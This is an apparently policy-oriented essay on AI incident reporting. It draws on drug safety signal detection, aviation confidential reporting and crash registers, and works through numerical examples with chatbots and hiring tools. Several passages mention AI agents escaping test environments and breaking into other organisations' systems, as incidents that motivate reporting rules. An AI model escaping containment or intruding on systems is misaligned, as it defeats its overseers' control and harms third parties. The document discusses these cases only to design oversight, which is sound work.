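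A return for hiring tools could be short, with each employer naming the tool and its version and giving the number of applicants and selections in each group. A regulator could then compare selection rates, but it would need to do so within each employer before combining the results, because raw totals can mislead. Suppose one employer has 80 younger and 20 older applicants and interviews 30% of each group. Another has 20 younger and 80 older applicants and interviews 10% of each group. Neither treats the groups differently, yet together they interview 26 of 100 younger applicants and 14 of 100 older ones, so the older group's interview rate is only 0.54 times the younger group's.

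Returns also supply the number of people exposed to a tool, which incident counts lack. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that starts with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, what harm to count and over what period. For the hiring tool, the question could be how many fewer older applicants than expected are selected each year when employers screen them with it.

Suppose that a year later 100 employers use the tool, and a partial fix has raised the older group's selection rate from 15% to 17%. The number of missing selections rises from 250 to 300, because 3% of 10,000 applicants is more than 5% of 5,000. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", because more people are exposed but each faces less harm. Judged only by the number of missing selections, the tool would seem to have become worse.

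| | Event report | Periodic return |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts it | Somebody's discovery | A date in the calendar |
| What it covers | One event or fault | Every decision, favourable or not |
| Who can see a gap like the one above | Someone who has already pooled the results | The regulator, once it pools the returns |
| Typical speed | Days or weeks | A year or more |
| Cause of the harm | The company has to investigate | Not shown |
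| Sensitive data needed | Mainly about the people involved | About every applicant |

### Reporting it or measuring it

The best reason to keep discrimination inside incident law is that a report under the AI Act requires the provider to investigate and correct the fault, and the authority to respond. A data return doesn't by itself require anyone to fix anything. Some statistical discrimination also has a clear beginning. If a vendor updates its tool in March and the ratio drops from 0.95 to 0.75, the update is as distinct an event as a crash. With only a yearly return, the fault could remain for months.

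The EU's list includes fundamental rights alongside health and property. Dropping fundamental rights because violations are hard to see would also be wrong in principle, since it would favour the companies whose discrimination is hardest to detect.

The argument for periodic measurement is that it makes comparing groups compulsory, whereas a duty to report incidents takes effect only after somebody has made the comparison. Regular reports also mean that nobody has to decide when the incident began or which of the fifty employers should have noticed it.

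Measurement has drawbacks. Someone has to hold sensitive data about every applicant, including the great majority whom no one has wronged. Some groups will be too small to test, even after pooling. Employers can also improve their figures by changing whom they count as an applicant, for instance by leaving out people an earlier filter removed.

Measurement is clearly better for finding the harm, because in the worked case an event report would probably never arrive. Incident law is better for getting the fault fixed. A regulator could use both by sending the pooled result to the vendor. The vendor could then no longer claim to be unaware, and its deadline for filing an incident report would start.

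The regulator would need a threshold that accounts for both the size of a gap and the strength of the evidence. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 20% and 19.6% would give a z of about 7, higher than in the worked case, although the ratio would be 0.98. Requiring a ratio below 0.8 and a z above 2 would exclude both that trivial gap and the lone employer with 20 and 15.

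## How drug regulators find rare harms among routine reports

In pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval, drug regulators have long used thresholds that combine the size of a gap with the strength of the evidence. The same databases hold millions of reports of headaches and rashes and far fewer of liver failure, so the field is a good test of whether one system can handle both routine and rare harms.

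Regulators need this monitoring because trials are too small to reveal rare reactions. Suppose a new migraine drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and its maker tests it on 3,000 people. The chance that nobody in the trial suffers liver failure is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74%. If doctors then prescribe the drug to two million people, about 200 will suffer liver failure.

### From a patient to a warning

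Suppose a woman takes a drug and her liver fails. Her doctor can report it to the FDA, the US medicines regulator, but doesn't have to. The manufacturer must report the cases it learns of. Nobody who reports a case has to prove that the drug caused it. Wei and Heim describe MedWatch, the FDA's reporting programme, as one main system with different forms for different kinds of reporter.

The report then goes through five steps:

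1. Someone codes the reaction, which means translating the doctor's words into a standard term from MedDRA, an international medical dictionary. Otherwise software would count "liver failure" and "her liver packed up" as different events.
2. Staff and software remove duplicates. The doctor, the hospital and the manufacturer may all report the same patient, and one case would then look like three.
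3. Software screens the database for drugs and events that appear together unusually often.
4. Experts read the reports behind each flagged combination. They might check when the woman started the drug, what else she was taking, and whether she improved after stopping.
5. The regulator decides what to do. It can keep watching, ask the company for a study, change the leaflet or restrict the drug.

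A pattern that warrants this kind of investigation is called a signal. The European Medicines Agency's guide *Signal management* explains that a signal does not mean the medicine caused the harm, since an illness or another medicine could be the cause.

The woman's case will probably end up in several databases. If the manufacturer also sells the drug in Europe, it has to report the case to EudraVigilance, the European database. Nearly two thirds of the reports EudraVigilance received in 2025 concerned patients outside the European Economic Area, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EMA forwarded 658,743 reports that year to the World Health Organization, whose centre in Uppsala pools reports from around the world.

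EudraVigilance also counts cases separately from reports. By the end of 2025, it held 31.3 million reports about 17.9 million cases, because later reports often add information about the same patient.

Very few reports lead to a change:

| Stage | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports about approved medicines | 1,765,581 |
| Statistical summaries for regulators | 14,555, on 2,799 substances |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
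| Confirmed signals that the EU's safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Recommended changes to product information | 26 |

EMA also finds potential signals in scientific journals, and national regulators supplied 27 of the 60 confirmed signals, so each row is not simply a selection from the one above. Even with these additional sources, there was only about one confirmed signal for every 29,000 reports. Of the other 34 confirmed signals, the committee decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12, sent one to a formal review, and was still assessing 21 at the end of the year.

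Some signals concern reactions that doctors already know about. In 2025, the committee examined a new aspect of a known risk of clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells. Its review led to a letter to doctors and new product information. A reporting system for AI would likewise need to keep monitoring known harms, since they can become more frequent or severe.

European regulators also ran a pilot in which companies looked for signals in the shared database. Between February 2018 and December 2025, companies sent in 61 separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one, and the EU has ended the pilot. This result is a reason for AI regulators to plan on doing their own analysis, although the pilot covered only selected substances and so doesn't prove that companies are bad at this work.

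### Two speeds of reporting

US rules require manufacturers to report a reaction within 15 days if it is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include those that kill the patient, threaten their life, put them in hospital or leave them disabled. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it. Manufacturers include other reactions in periodic reports, which are due every quarter for the first three years after approval and then every year.

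The EU sorts individual reports by seriousness alone. Companies have 15 days to report serious reactions and 90 days to report the rest. The liver failure would be urgent in both the United States and the EU. If the FDA later added liver failure to the label, a similar case would stop being urgent in the United States but not in the EU. Companies in the EU also write periodic reviews of each medicine's benefits and risks.

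Under the American approach, AI developers would report new kinds of failure quickly and only summarise familiar ones, which would save a regulator a lot of reading. But the regulator would have to keep the list of familiar failures itself. Regulators review a medicine's label, whereas an AI developer writes its own documentation and could list every failure it can imagine, so that nothing would ever count as unexpected. Novelty is also a poor guide for the gravest events, since a second theft of a dangerous model is as urgent as the first. The European approach avoids this problem.

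Reporting in medicine also starts before a drug is approved. Sponsors of clinical trials must report suspected reactions that are serious and unexpected. EudraVigilance keeps these reports in a separate section, which held about 551,000 cases by the end of 2025. A comparable rule for AI would cover the tests that agents escaped from in 2026. Some lawyers consider those tests exempt from the EU's AI Act.

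### How screening works

The main method is to compare proportions. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes it as dividing an event's share of the reports about one product by the share expected if the product and the event were unrelated. The expected share comes from reports about the other products in the database.

Here is how it would work for an invented chatbot, A, in a database of complaints about chatbots:

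| | Self-harm | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other chatbots | c = 200 | d = 19,800 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, is:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/1,000) / (200/20,000) = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4

The share of reports that involve self-harm is therefore four times as high for chatbot A as for other chatbots. This doesn't mean that A's users are four times as likely to harm themselves.

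A second number, chi-squared, measures how unlikely such a gap would be by chance. Self-harm accounts for 240 of all 21,000 reports, or 1.14%. At that rate, chatbot A would have about 11.4 self-harm reports, so it has 28.6 more than expected. Squaring 28.6 and dividing by 11.4 gives about 71. Doing the same for the other three cells and adding the results gives a chi-squared of about 76.

A common rule flags a combination if it has at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. (A chi-squared of 4 is equivalent to the z of 2 in the hiring example.) Chatbot A easily meets all three conditions, so a reviewer would read the 40 reports.

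EMA prefers to use the lower end of the PRR's confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For chatbot A, the 95% interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.6. A new chatbot with one self-harm report out of 25 would also have a PRR of 4, but its interval would start at about 0.6. It would not be flagged, because 0.6 is below 1, the value that means no difference. EMA warns against setting the threshold for the lower end higher than 1, because that could hide a real but modest risk. To reduce false alarms, it recommends raising the minimum number of reports instead.

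#### Two alternatives

The reporting odds ratio, (a/b) / (c/d), compares odds rather than shares and is about 4.1 for chatbot A. The two measures are nearly equal when an event makes up a small share of the reports.

Bayesian methods start from the assumption that a product and an event are probably unrelated, and let the data overcome it. Bate and Evans discuss several in *Quantitative signal detection using spontaneous ADR reporting*, including the information component. One common version is:

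IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

The added halves matter only when the numbers are small. The new chatbot has one report, compared with about 0.25 expected from the database, which gives a ratio of 4. The added halves reduce this to 2. For chatbot A, they reduce the ratio only from 3.5 to 3.4. Statisticians call this effect shrinkage, and it keeps one or two reports from looking like a serious problem.

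The EMA cites studies in which different formulas for flagging possible drug reactions performed about equally well once researchers chose suitable thresholds. Raising the threshold keeps false alarms from overwhelming reviewers, but raising it too far delays or prevents the discovery of real reactions.

Even a well-tuned statistical screening system misses many harms. Researchers looked back at 405 important adverse reactions that regulators added to the product information of European medicines between 2003 and 2007. Screening would have found 54% of them earlier than other methods did and 20% later. It found no sign of the other 27% during the study. For each reaction it caught early, reviewers would have had to assess about seven flagged combinations of drug and reaction.

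### Events that one report is enough to flag

Suppose one of the 1,000 reports about chatbot A is of stolen model weights, and no other developer has reported a theft. The PRR can't be calculated because c is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. The three-report rule would also exclude the theft. Lowering the minimum to one report would not help much, because the software would then flag every odd event reported once.

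To find rare harms among routine reports, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a list of designated medical events. These are conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. Reviewers look at every report of a listed condition, whatever the statistics show. The list, which EMA calls a "safety net", leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, because a single report of one is weak evidence that a medicine caused it.

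A similar list for AI could include the theft of a frontier model's weights and an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems. Both are serious, and AI's role in them is much easier to establish than a drug's role in a patient's illness.

Suicide is harder to include on such a list. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, many will die by suicide for reasons unrelated to it. EMA cautions that prioritizing every report of a death could produce many false signals. A narrower entry might work, such as a death or hospital stay after a chatbot encouraged self-harm. The transcript could show what the chatbot wrote, whereas drug reports rarely contain such direct evidence. Other reports of self-harm would go through the statistical screen.

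A list only determines which reports the agency reads first. Someone still has to send them, and California's SB 53 does not require a report of a theft that injures nobody.

### What distorts the numbers

#### Under-reporting

Most drug reactions go unreported. In the 37 studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed in 2006, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. In 2025, European patients and consumers sent only about 6% of EudraVigilance's reports, 11% fewer reports than in 2024.

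The PRR stays the same if people under-report everything equally. If nine out of ten people in each cell of the table had stayed silent, chatbot A would have 4 self-harm reports out of 100 and the others 20 out of 2,000. The PRR would still be 4, with a chi-squared of nearly 8.

Underreporting is rarely uniform. A teenager may hide self-harm from everyone but complain about a billing error. If this pattern is more common with one chatbot than with others, perhaps because its users are younger, that chatbot will look safer than it is.

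#### Publicity

News coverage can produce reports without any new harm. Suppose news of a lawsuit against chatbot A's maker prompts 40 more people to report self-harm from previous years. The chatbot now has 80 such reports out of 1,040, and its PRR rises to 7.7.

EMA's guideline lists publicity about unfounded concerns among the reasons for a sudden rise in reports. Coverage of one harm raises the PRR directly, while general publicity about a product distorts it less because it also brings in other complaints. A reviewer can check when the events happened and how many people had reported them before the coverage began. Even if the lawsuit caused the jump, as the maker claims, the original 40 reports would still need an explanation.

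#### Masking

When one product is notorious for a harm, reports about it can hide the same harm in other products. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 reports about other chatbots concern chatbot B, and 1,000 of those mention self-harm. The remaining 15,000 contain 150 self-harm reports, or 1%, so self-harm makes up 5.75% of all 20,000. Chatbot A's share is still 4%, so its PRR falls to 0.7 and it looks safer than average. If analysts leave out chatbot B, the PRR returns to 4.

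A fault that all chatbots share is harder to correct for. If every chatbot reinforces users' delusions to the same degree, none will stand out. Analysts could compare chatbots with other AI systems, but then nearly all chatbots would be flagged for self-harm, because reports about hiring tools and scan readers seldom involve it. EMA faces a similar problem when it analyses a group of patients who mostly take the same class of drug. It suggests examining the group and the whole database in parallel, which would also make sense for chatbots.

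### Applying these methods to AI

An AI regulator could calculate a PRR without knowing how many people use each product, which is useful because developers don't always publish that number. But chatbot A's PRR would be 4 whether it had one million users or a hundred million, although the same 40 reports would suggest a much higher risk with one million. A product's PRR can also rise when the product improves. If the maker fixed most of chatbot A's other faults and those complaints fell from 960 to 360, its PRR would rise to 10 without any increase in self-harm.

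Drug makers estimate in their periodic reports how many patients have taken a medicine. AI developers could give more accurate figures, since their logs record how many people used a product and for how long, but California's SB 243 does not require them to report the number of users.

#### Changing versions

A medicine's active ingredient stays the same for decades, while a developer can replace a chatbot's model overnight. EMA says routine screening mostly assumes that the link between a product and a reaction stays constant. The exceptions it mentions include new patterns of use and manufacturing faults, and a bad model update resembles a faulty batch of medicine.

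Reports should therefore name the version, but dividing them by version can hide a signal. Suppose chatbot A's 1,000 reports are split evenly among 20 versions, and two of each version's 50 reports mention self-harm. Every version has a PRR of 4, but none has the three self-harm reports that the common rule requires. A regulator would need to screen both the product as a whole and each version. Users often don't know which version they used, so the developer would have to supply it from its records.

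Researchers have tested screening drug reports monthly, and regulators screen more often during mass vaccination campaigns. With monthly screening, a regulator might not discover a dangerous AI update until after the developer had withdrawn it.

#### Missing codes

MedDRA has terms for self-harm and psychosis but was not designed for what a chatbot does, such as encouraging a delusion or making a user dependent on it. In the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the psychiatrist John Torous says that researchers have neither a list of harms caused by AI nor methods to measure them. He adds that many focus on suicide, but that less severe harms also need attention. The preprint *Digital Adverse Events* argues that the popular label "AI-induced psychosis" is too narrow and implies a causal link that the evidence doesn't support.

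Inconsistent codes can erase a signal. Suppose chatbot A's maker divides its 40 reports equally among "self-harm", "suicidal thoughts", "harmful advice" and "emotional crisis", while other companies file all such cases under "self-harm". Chatbot A then has 10 self-harm reports out of 1,000, or 1%, and its PRR is 1.

EMA merges two terms as synonyms if a person reporting a single patient might not know which one to use without a specialist's assessment. That test would merge at least the first two labels here. EMA also treats misuse, overdose and medication errors as circumstances rather than reactions, and advises analysts to show how often they occur but not to compare products on them. Similarly, an AI incident form could record separately whether the user deliberately bypassed the chatbot's safeguards.

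### Proposals and trials in 2025 and 2026

Public knowledge of psychiatric harm from chatbots still comes largely from the press. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) identified 71 news articles about only 36 separate cases. The coverage concentrated on severe outcomes, particularly suicides of young people, and Chung and colleagues warn that it cannot establish what caused these outcomes. Reiter (2026) observes that people could report their own cases to public databases, but that most have never heard of these databases.

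The American Medical Association has asked Congress to require safety monitoring and adverse event reporting for mental health chatbots, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA urges lawmakers to implement stronger safeguards for AI chatbots*. It also wants Congress to clarify when such tools count as medical devices (MedCity News, 2026). Device rules include reporting duties, but they normally don't cover a companion chatbot that makes no medical claims.

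#### A narrow duty with voluntary reports

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) make the most developed American proposal in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, which reviews reporting systems for medicines, transport and cybersecurity. They would at first require AI developers to report only narrowly defined, severe events, and let anyone report lesser harms voluntarily. They would use existing reporting systems where suitable, so reports of a faulty diagnostic tool would go to the FDA. They worry most that broad or vague duties would discourage reporting or swamp the agency with poor data.

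That is a sensible way to find stolen models and escaped agents, but it would weaken statistical screening. The PRR depends on routine complaints as much as on severe ones. In the example, 20,760 of the 21,000 reports have nothing to do with self-harm, and without them regulators would have no normal share of self-harm reports to compare with chatbot A's. Voluntary reports would provide some background, but it would vary with each product's publicity and its users' habits.

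A regulator could avoid both problems by collecting only totals for routine complaints. The formula uses only four numbers, so each developer could send a quarterly count of complaints by type, product and version, and keep the individual records in case the regulator asks for them. This would also protect users' conversations. Developers would have to use the same codes and remove duplicates in the same way, and the regulator would have to check that they did.

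#### The British trial

Britain has gone furthest in applying a drug reporting system to AI. Its Yellow Card scheme, which began as a way to report reactions to medicines, now has a service for software and AI. The country's medicines regulator, the MHRA, urges family doctors to report even seemingly minor errors in AI tools, such as invented details in an appointment summary, according to Pulse's *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme*.

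Under rules that took effect in June 2025, manufacturers of medical devices, including devices that use AI, must report each serious incident to the MHRA and investigate it. They must also report significant increases in incidents that are not individually reportable. For example, a manufacturer must report a case in which an AI tool that reads scans misses a tumour and the patient suffers serious harm. It must also report the increase if small measuring errors become much more common after an update.

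Early evidence suggests that opening a reporting channel is not enough. An independent commission on AI in healthcare heard about under-reporting and inconsistent reports, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability* (2026). The law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* notes that many clinicians did not know that the Yellow Card scheme covers AI devices. Doctors still do not report most drug reactions after decades of being asked to, so voluntary AI reports will probably remain sparse for years.

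In September 2026, the commission recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working lives, because their behaviour can change after approval (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). HTN adds that manufacturers would have a process for reporting declining performance. These reports could reveal a problem before it hurts enough patients to produce a statistical signal.

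#### The cost of reading the reports

Screening on this scale is expensive. The FDA used to spend about $37 million a year running seven databases, which processed about six million reports a year. In March 2026 it began replacing them with a single system, which it expects to save about $120 million over five years. By comparison, the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main centre of expertise on AI safety, had a 2024 budget of $10 million, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

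FDA researchers Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Does generative AI mean the "end of history" for pharmacovigilance automation* that AI software can increasingly check reports for missing information, find duplicates and extract the main facts. A regulator of AI could therefore process many routine reports with a small staff. It would still need specialists to judge whether a chatbot contributed to a death, and different specialists to investigate a stolen model.

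## Publishing reports or keeping them confidential

A regulator could find a dangerous pattern in thousands of AI incident reports without publishing any of them. Whether outsiders may read the reports is a separate decision, and the options go beyond open and closed. An incident can involve four different secrets:

- who reported it
- which company was responsible
- the technical details
- the fact that anything happened at all

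A reporting system can keep the reporter's identity, the developer's identity or the technical details confidential and publish the rest. In the case of the escaped agent, the engineer who raised the alarm may want to stay anonymous, the developer would prefer not to be named publicly, and someone could misuse the details of how the agent escaped. But other developers with similar test environments need to know that an agent got out, even if they never learn whose it was.

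### Who can see what

California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, along with companies' summaries of risks from internal use and reports by employees. Before officials share a report with legislators or other agencies, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The state's yearly summary must leave out anything that would compromise these.

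The summary also has to be anonymised, which is difficult with so few companies. If it describes one loss of control and only a handful of developers train models that large, journalists will guess which developer was responsible, and the others will come under suspicion too. The Office of Emergency Services could prevent this by keeping the summary vague, but then nobody would learn much from it.

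The EU AI Act leaves more to officials' judgement. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests, and Article 55 applies the same rules to information from the providers of the most capable models. These rules don't automatically make an incident's existence secret. EU product law requires market surveillance authorities to publish information they consider relevant to protecting users, so the Spanish authority could warn employers about a named hiring tool. But the Act doesn't create a public register of serious incidents.

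People in the EU can also request documents from the Commission. It may withhold them to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. California's exemption does not include this public-interest test.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Open database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | Hidden from the public | Authorities know the company; data protection law covers individuals | Contributors can choose to be named |
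| Which company | The state knows; the yearly summary does not name it | Authorities know and may name it in a warning | Usually named |
| Technical details | Only a short description, closed to the public | Authorities can obtain them but must protect secrets | Whatever the press or the company has published |
| That it happened | Public only as part of a yearly summary | Public if an authority decides to announce it | Public, if someone has already published it |

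### The case for secrecy

The main argument for confidentiality is that people report more candidly when reporting can't hurt them. Wei and Heim find that a primary reason individuals stay silent is fear of being identified and then facing retaliation or a damaged reputation. This fear persists even in anonymous systems. Without confidentiality, people may also report only some kinds of incident, which would make the reports unrepresentative as well as few.

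Companies worry more about lawsuits, and a public incident report would be easier for a plaintiff to use than an internal one. Wei and Heim cite research on firms that deliberately keep less documentation because they expect it to end up in court. An AI developer that did the same would have less to learn from.

Security is a stronger reason for secrecy in AI than in most industries. A full report on an agent could include its permissions, its memory, the tools it can reach and the messages it exchanges. Together, these details would help someone attack it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that such reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting infrastructure. Keeping reports confidential therefore doesn't remove the security problem. A government office that stores detailed accounts of how frontier models escape would need excellent security, and it would be safer if it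 didn't collect details it had no use for.

Trade secrets deserve some protection too, since a competitor could learn from a report how a developer trains or tests its models. But this argument doesn't justify withholding parts of a report that reveal no trade secrets, such as the fact that a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

### The case for openness

People can protect themselves only from dangers they know about. A parent who learns that a particular chatbot has encouraged self-harm can take it off a child's phone, and an employer who learns that a hiring tool is biased can stop using it. A confidential report to a state agency helps neither of them unless the agency issues a warning.

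Publication also lets outsiders check the work of companies and regulators. A researcher might notice that three companies have described the same fault in different words. Hoefer adds that evaluators could test for behaviour that has actually occurred, and that insurers could learn which controls reduce risk.

Publishing reports also puts pressure on companies, which have more reason to fix a fault if their customers can read about it. Regulators need pressure too because, as Wei and Heim point out, an agency may avoid asking for reports that could make it look bad. If all the reports are secret, the public can't easily tell whether a year had few incidents or the regulator wasn't paying attention.

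Critics of SB 53 made a similar complaint before it took effect. CalMatters reported that the public would not have access to the incident reports, that even legislators might receive redacted copies, and that the yearly summary would not reveal which models posed a threat. These limits are harder to defend because the law's own findings, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), call "public-facing information sharing" a key instrument for increasing transparency.

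The short description that SB 53 requires gives the state little to check. This weakens one possible defense of the law, that the state can check incidents on the public's behalf.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was created because a safety warning stayed inside one airline. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles Airport misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

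The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to run a reporting system because NASA does not punish pilots. The system received its first reports in April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes four principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the system is independent of the regulator.

The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It received 8,846 in February 2026, a slower month. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of those and flight attendants sent 1,302. Air traffic controllers and mechanics sent fewer than 300 each.

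After specialists anonymise a report, NASA may alert an organisation that can fix any hazard the report suggests. It has sent over 8,150 of these alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It also publishes some of the reports in an online database and a monthly newsletter. ASRS keeps the reporter's identity confidential but shares many of the details publicly, which is nearly the opposite of what a public AI incident database does.

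#### What the protection leaves out

FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that the ban on using reports to punish people does not cover information about crimes and accidents. People are not supposed to report these to ASRS. If they do, NASA forwards the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name still on it.

The FAA also waives penalties in some cases where it learns of a violation in some other way. The law firm Shackelford explains that the pilot must file a report within ten days of the incident. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have been found guilty of another in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the punishment, such as suspending the pilot's licence.

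#### Compulsory reports with protection in Europe

ASRS is voluntary, but confidentiality also works with compulsory reporting. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report listed types of dangerous event, including many that harmed nobody, within 72 hours. Their employer normally has another 72 hours to tell the authority. The regulation also provides for voluntary reports of anything not on the list.

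In return, employers may not punish staff for what they report. Governments must not bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn of only through a report, although criminal law still applies. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National databases omit the names of individuals, and the public sees only anonymised or combined information.

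This model suits frontier AI better than ASRS does, because it doesn't rely on companies to volunteer. It also protects individuals from their employers, which matters when an engineer's report would embarrass the company.

### Does protection increase reporting?

Some evidence suggests that protecting reports would encourage individuals to file them, but there is little evidence about companies. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Some of those physicians might still never file a report.

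Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 incident reports a year until 2001, when a new law guaranteed them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. The following year they filed more than 900. The size of the increase suggests that these protections helped, but the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to them alone.

The volume of reports to ASRS is limited evidence that protection encourages reporting, because nobody knows how many reports pilots would have sent without it. NASA runs a system for US railways on the same principles, but it has done much worse. By 2022, only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined, according to Wei and Heim, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. These figures don't show what share of railway workers the system covered. Protection was evidently not enough to persuade most companies to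 join. ASRS had an advantage because pilots could use it without their airline's permission.

Legal duties to report seem to matter more for companies. One analysis cited by Wei and Heim estimated that manufacturers filed 90% of the reports in the FDA's main database because the law required them to. AI developers are more like device manufacturers than pilots in this respect, so the evidence supports requiring developers to report incidents and protecting employees who tell the developer or the regulator what went wrong.

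### A crash register with the story missing

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is much more open. Since 2021, a standing order has required the companies it names to report crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA publishes the data every month, including the company's name, the vehicle model and the circumstances.

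NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect in June 2025 and made reporting easier for companies:

- They have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or put them in hospital. Less serious crashes of automated vehicles go into monthly reports.
- Many minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage no longer count.
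- A driver-assistance crash is no longer reportable merely because a vehicle needed towing.
- Usually only one company has to report each crash.
- Companies send updates only when they have new information, and no longer file monthly reports to say that nothing happened.

The order treats almost everything in a report as public, on the grounds that much of it is available from the police anyway. Companies may claim confidentiality for only three items, but these are the ones that best explain why a crash happened: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash.

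*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had used this exception to redact the written account in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, whereas GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none. Tesla accounts for about 85% of all such reports, so most reports in the public register lack a written account. NHTSA can still read the full text. Under the order, companies are supposed to keep their confidentiality claims narrow, but the information stays secret until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim, so a company that claims everything at least delays publication.

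In May 2026, Tesla lifted the redactions from its 17 reports on robotaxi crashes, which are separate from its driver-assistance reports. Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, a remote human operator was driving in at least two of the crashes, and one of these operators drove over a kerb into a metal fence. The redactions had hidden facts that partly cleared Tesla's software, as well as a problem with its remote driving that outsiders could not have guessed from the unredacted fields.

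#### Why named counts can mislead

Publishing company names can also mislead readers about whose cars crash more often. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, so readers can't work out a crash rate. Lambert, a critic of Tesla's redactions, accepts that the company's high crash count may partly reflect how much its customers use the technology.

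Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes how Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed the collection to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants to require any manufacturer that is technically able to monitor its vehicles to identify crashes. A public register of AI incidents would need a similar requirement.

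#### Where the order stands

The order runs until April 2028. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form and asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

NHTSA refused to add near misses to its reporting requirements because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It has found that even minor collisions are less likely than serious ones to give it something to act on. That is reasonable for a regulator with thousands of crashes to study, but the argument is weaker for frontier AI, where a regulator that waits for serious harm may have very few cases to learn from.

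### A safe harbour for AI developers

A safe harbour for AI could use the same limits as the aviation systems. Suppose an engineer at an AI company leaves a network connection open during a test, and an agent uses it to enter another internal system. The engineer reports the mistake, and the company tells the regulator within ten days. Under aviation-style rules, the company could not punish the engineer, and the regulator could not fine the company for the mistake.

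If another agent breaks into a different company in July, that is the equivalent of an accident, so the protection would not apply and the victim could sue.

Whether the plaintiff in that lawsuit should be able to use the May report as evidence is a difficult question. NASA removes the reporter's identity, so an ASRS report is of little use to a plaintiff, but removing identities would work less well with only a few developers. Lawmakers could instead bar the report as evidence while leaving the logs, emails and witnesses available. The developer could then report candidly, but could not hide a fact from the court by putting it in a report. US law already keeps the conclusions of federal air crash investigators out of suits for damages.

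A safe harbour also has to waive a penalty that people might otherwise face, or it gives them no reason to report. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because the FAA might find out anyway and suspend their licences. California has no penalty for failing to report an agent that escapes but injures nobody, so a safe harbour would not encourage developers to report one. It would help only if the state made such events reportable.

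### Disclosure in layers

Giving different people different information at different times would resolve much of the conflict between secrecy and openness. Software security has worked this way for years. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and give it time to fix the flaw, often 90 days, before publishing. An AI regime could have three layers of disclosure.

| Layer | Companion chatbot | Escaped agent |
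|---|---|---|
| Private notice, within days | The regulator learns of the hospital stay, the product and its version. It sees the transcript only if it needs to | The regulator and the company the agent broke into learn what happened and how. Other developers get a warning without the developer's name |
| Public summary, after a fix or a fixed maximum delay | The product, the safeguard that failed and the remedy, without the transcript or anything that could identify the user | The developer's name, what the agent did, which control failed and the remedy, without instructions that someone could reuse |
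| Combined data, every quarter or year | Cases by product and version, with the number of users | Escapes and near misses by type |

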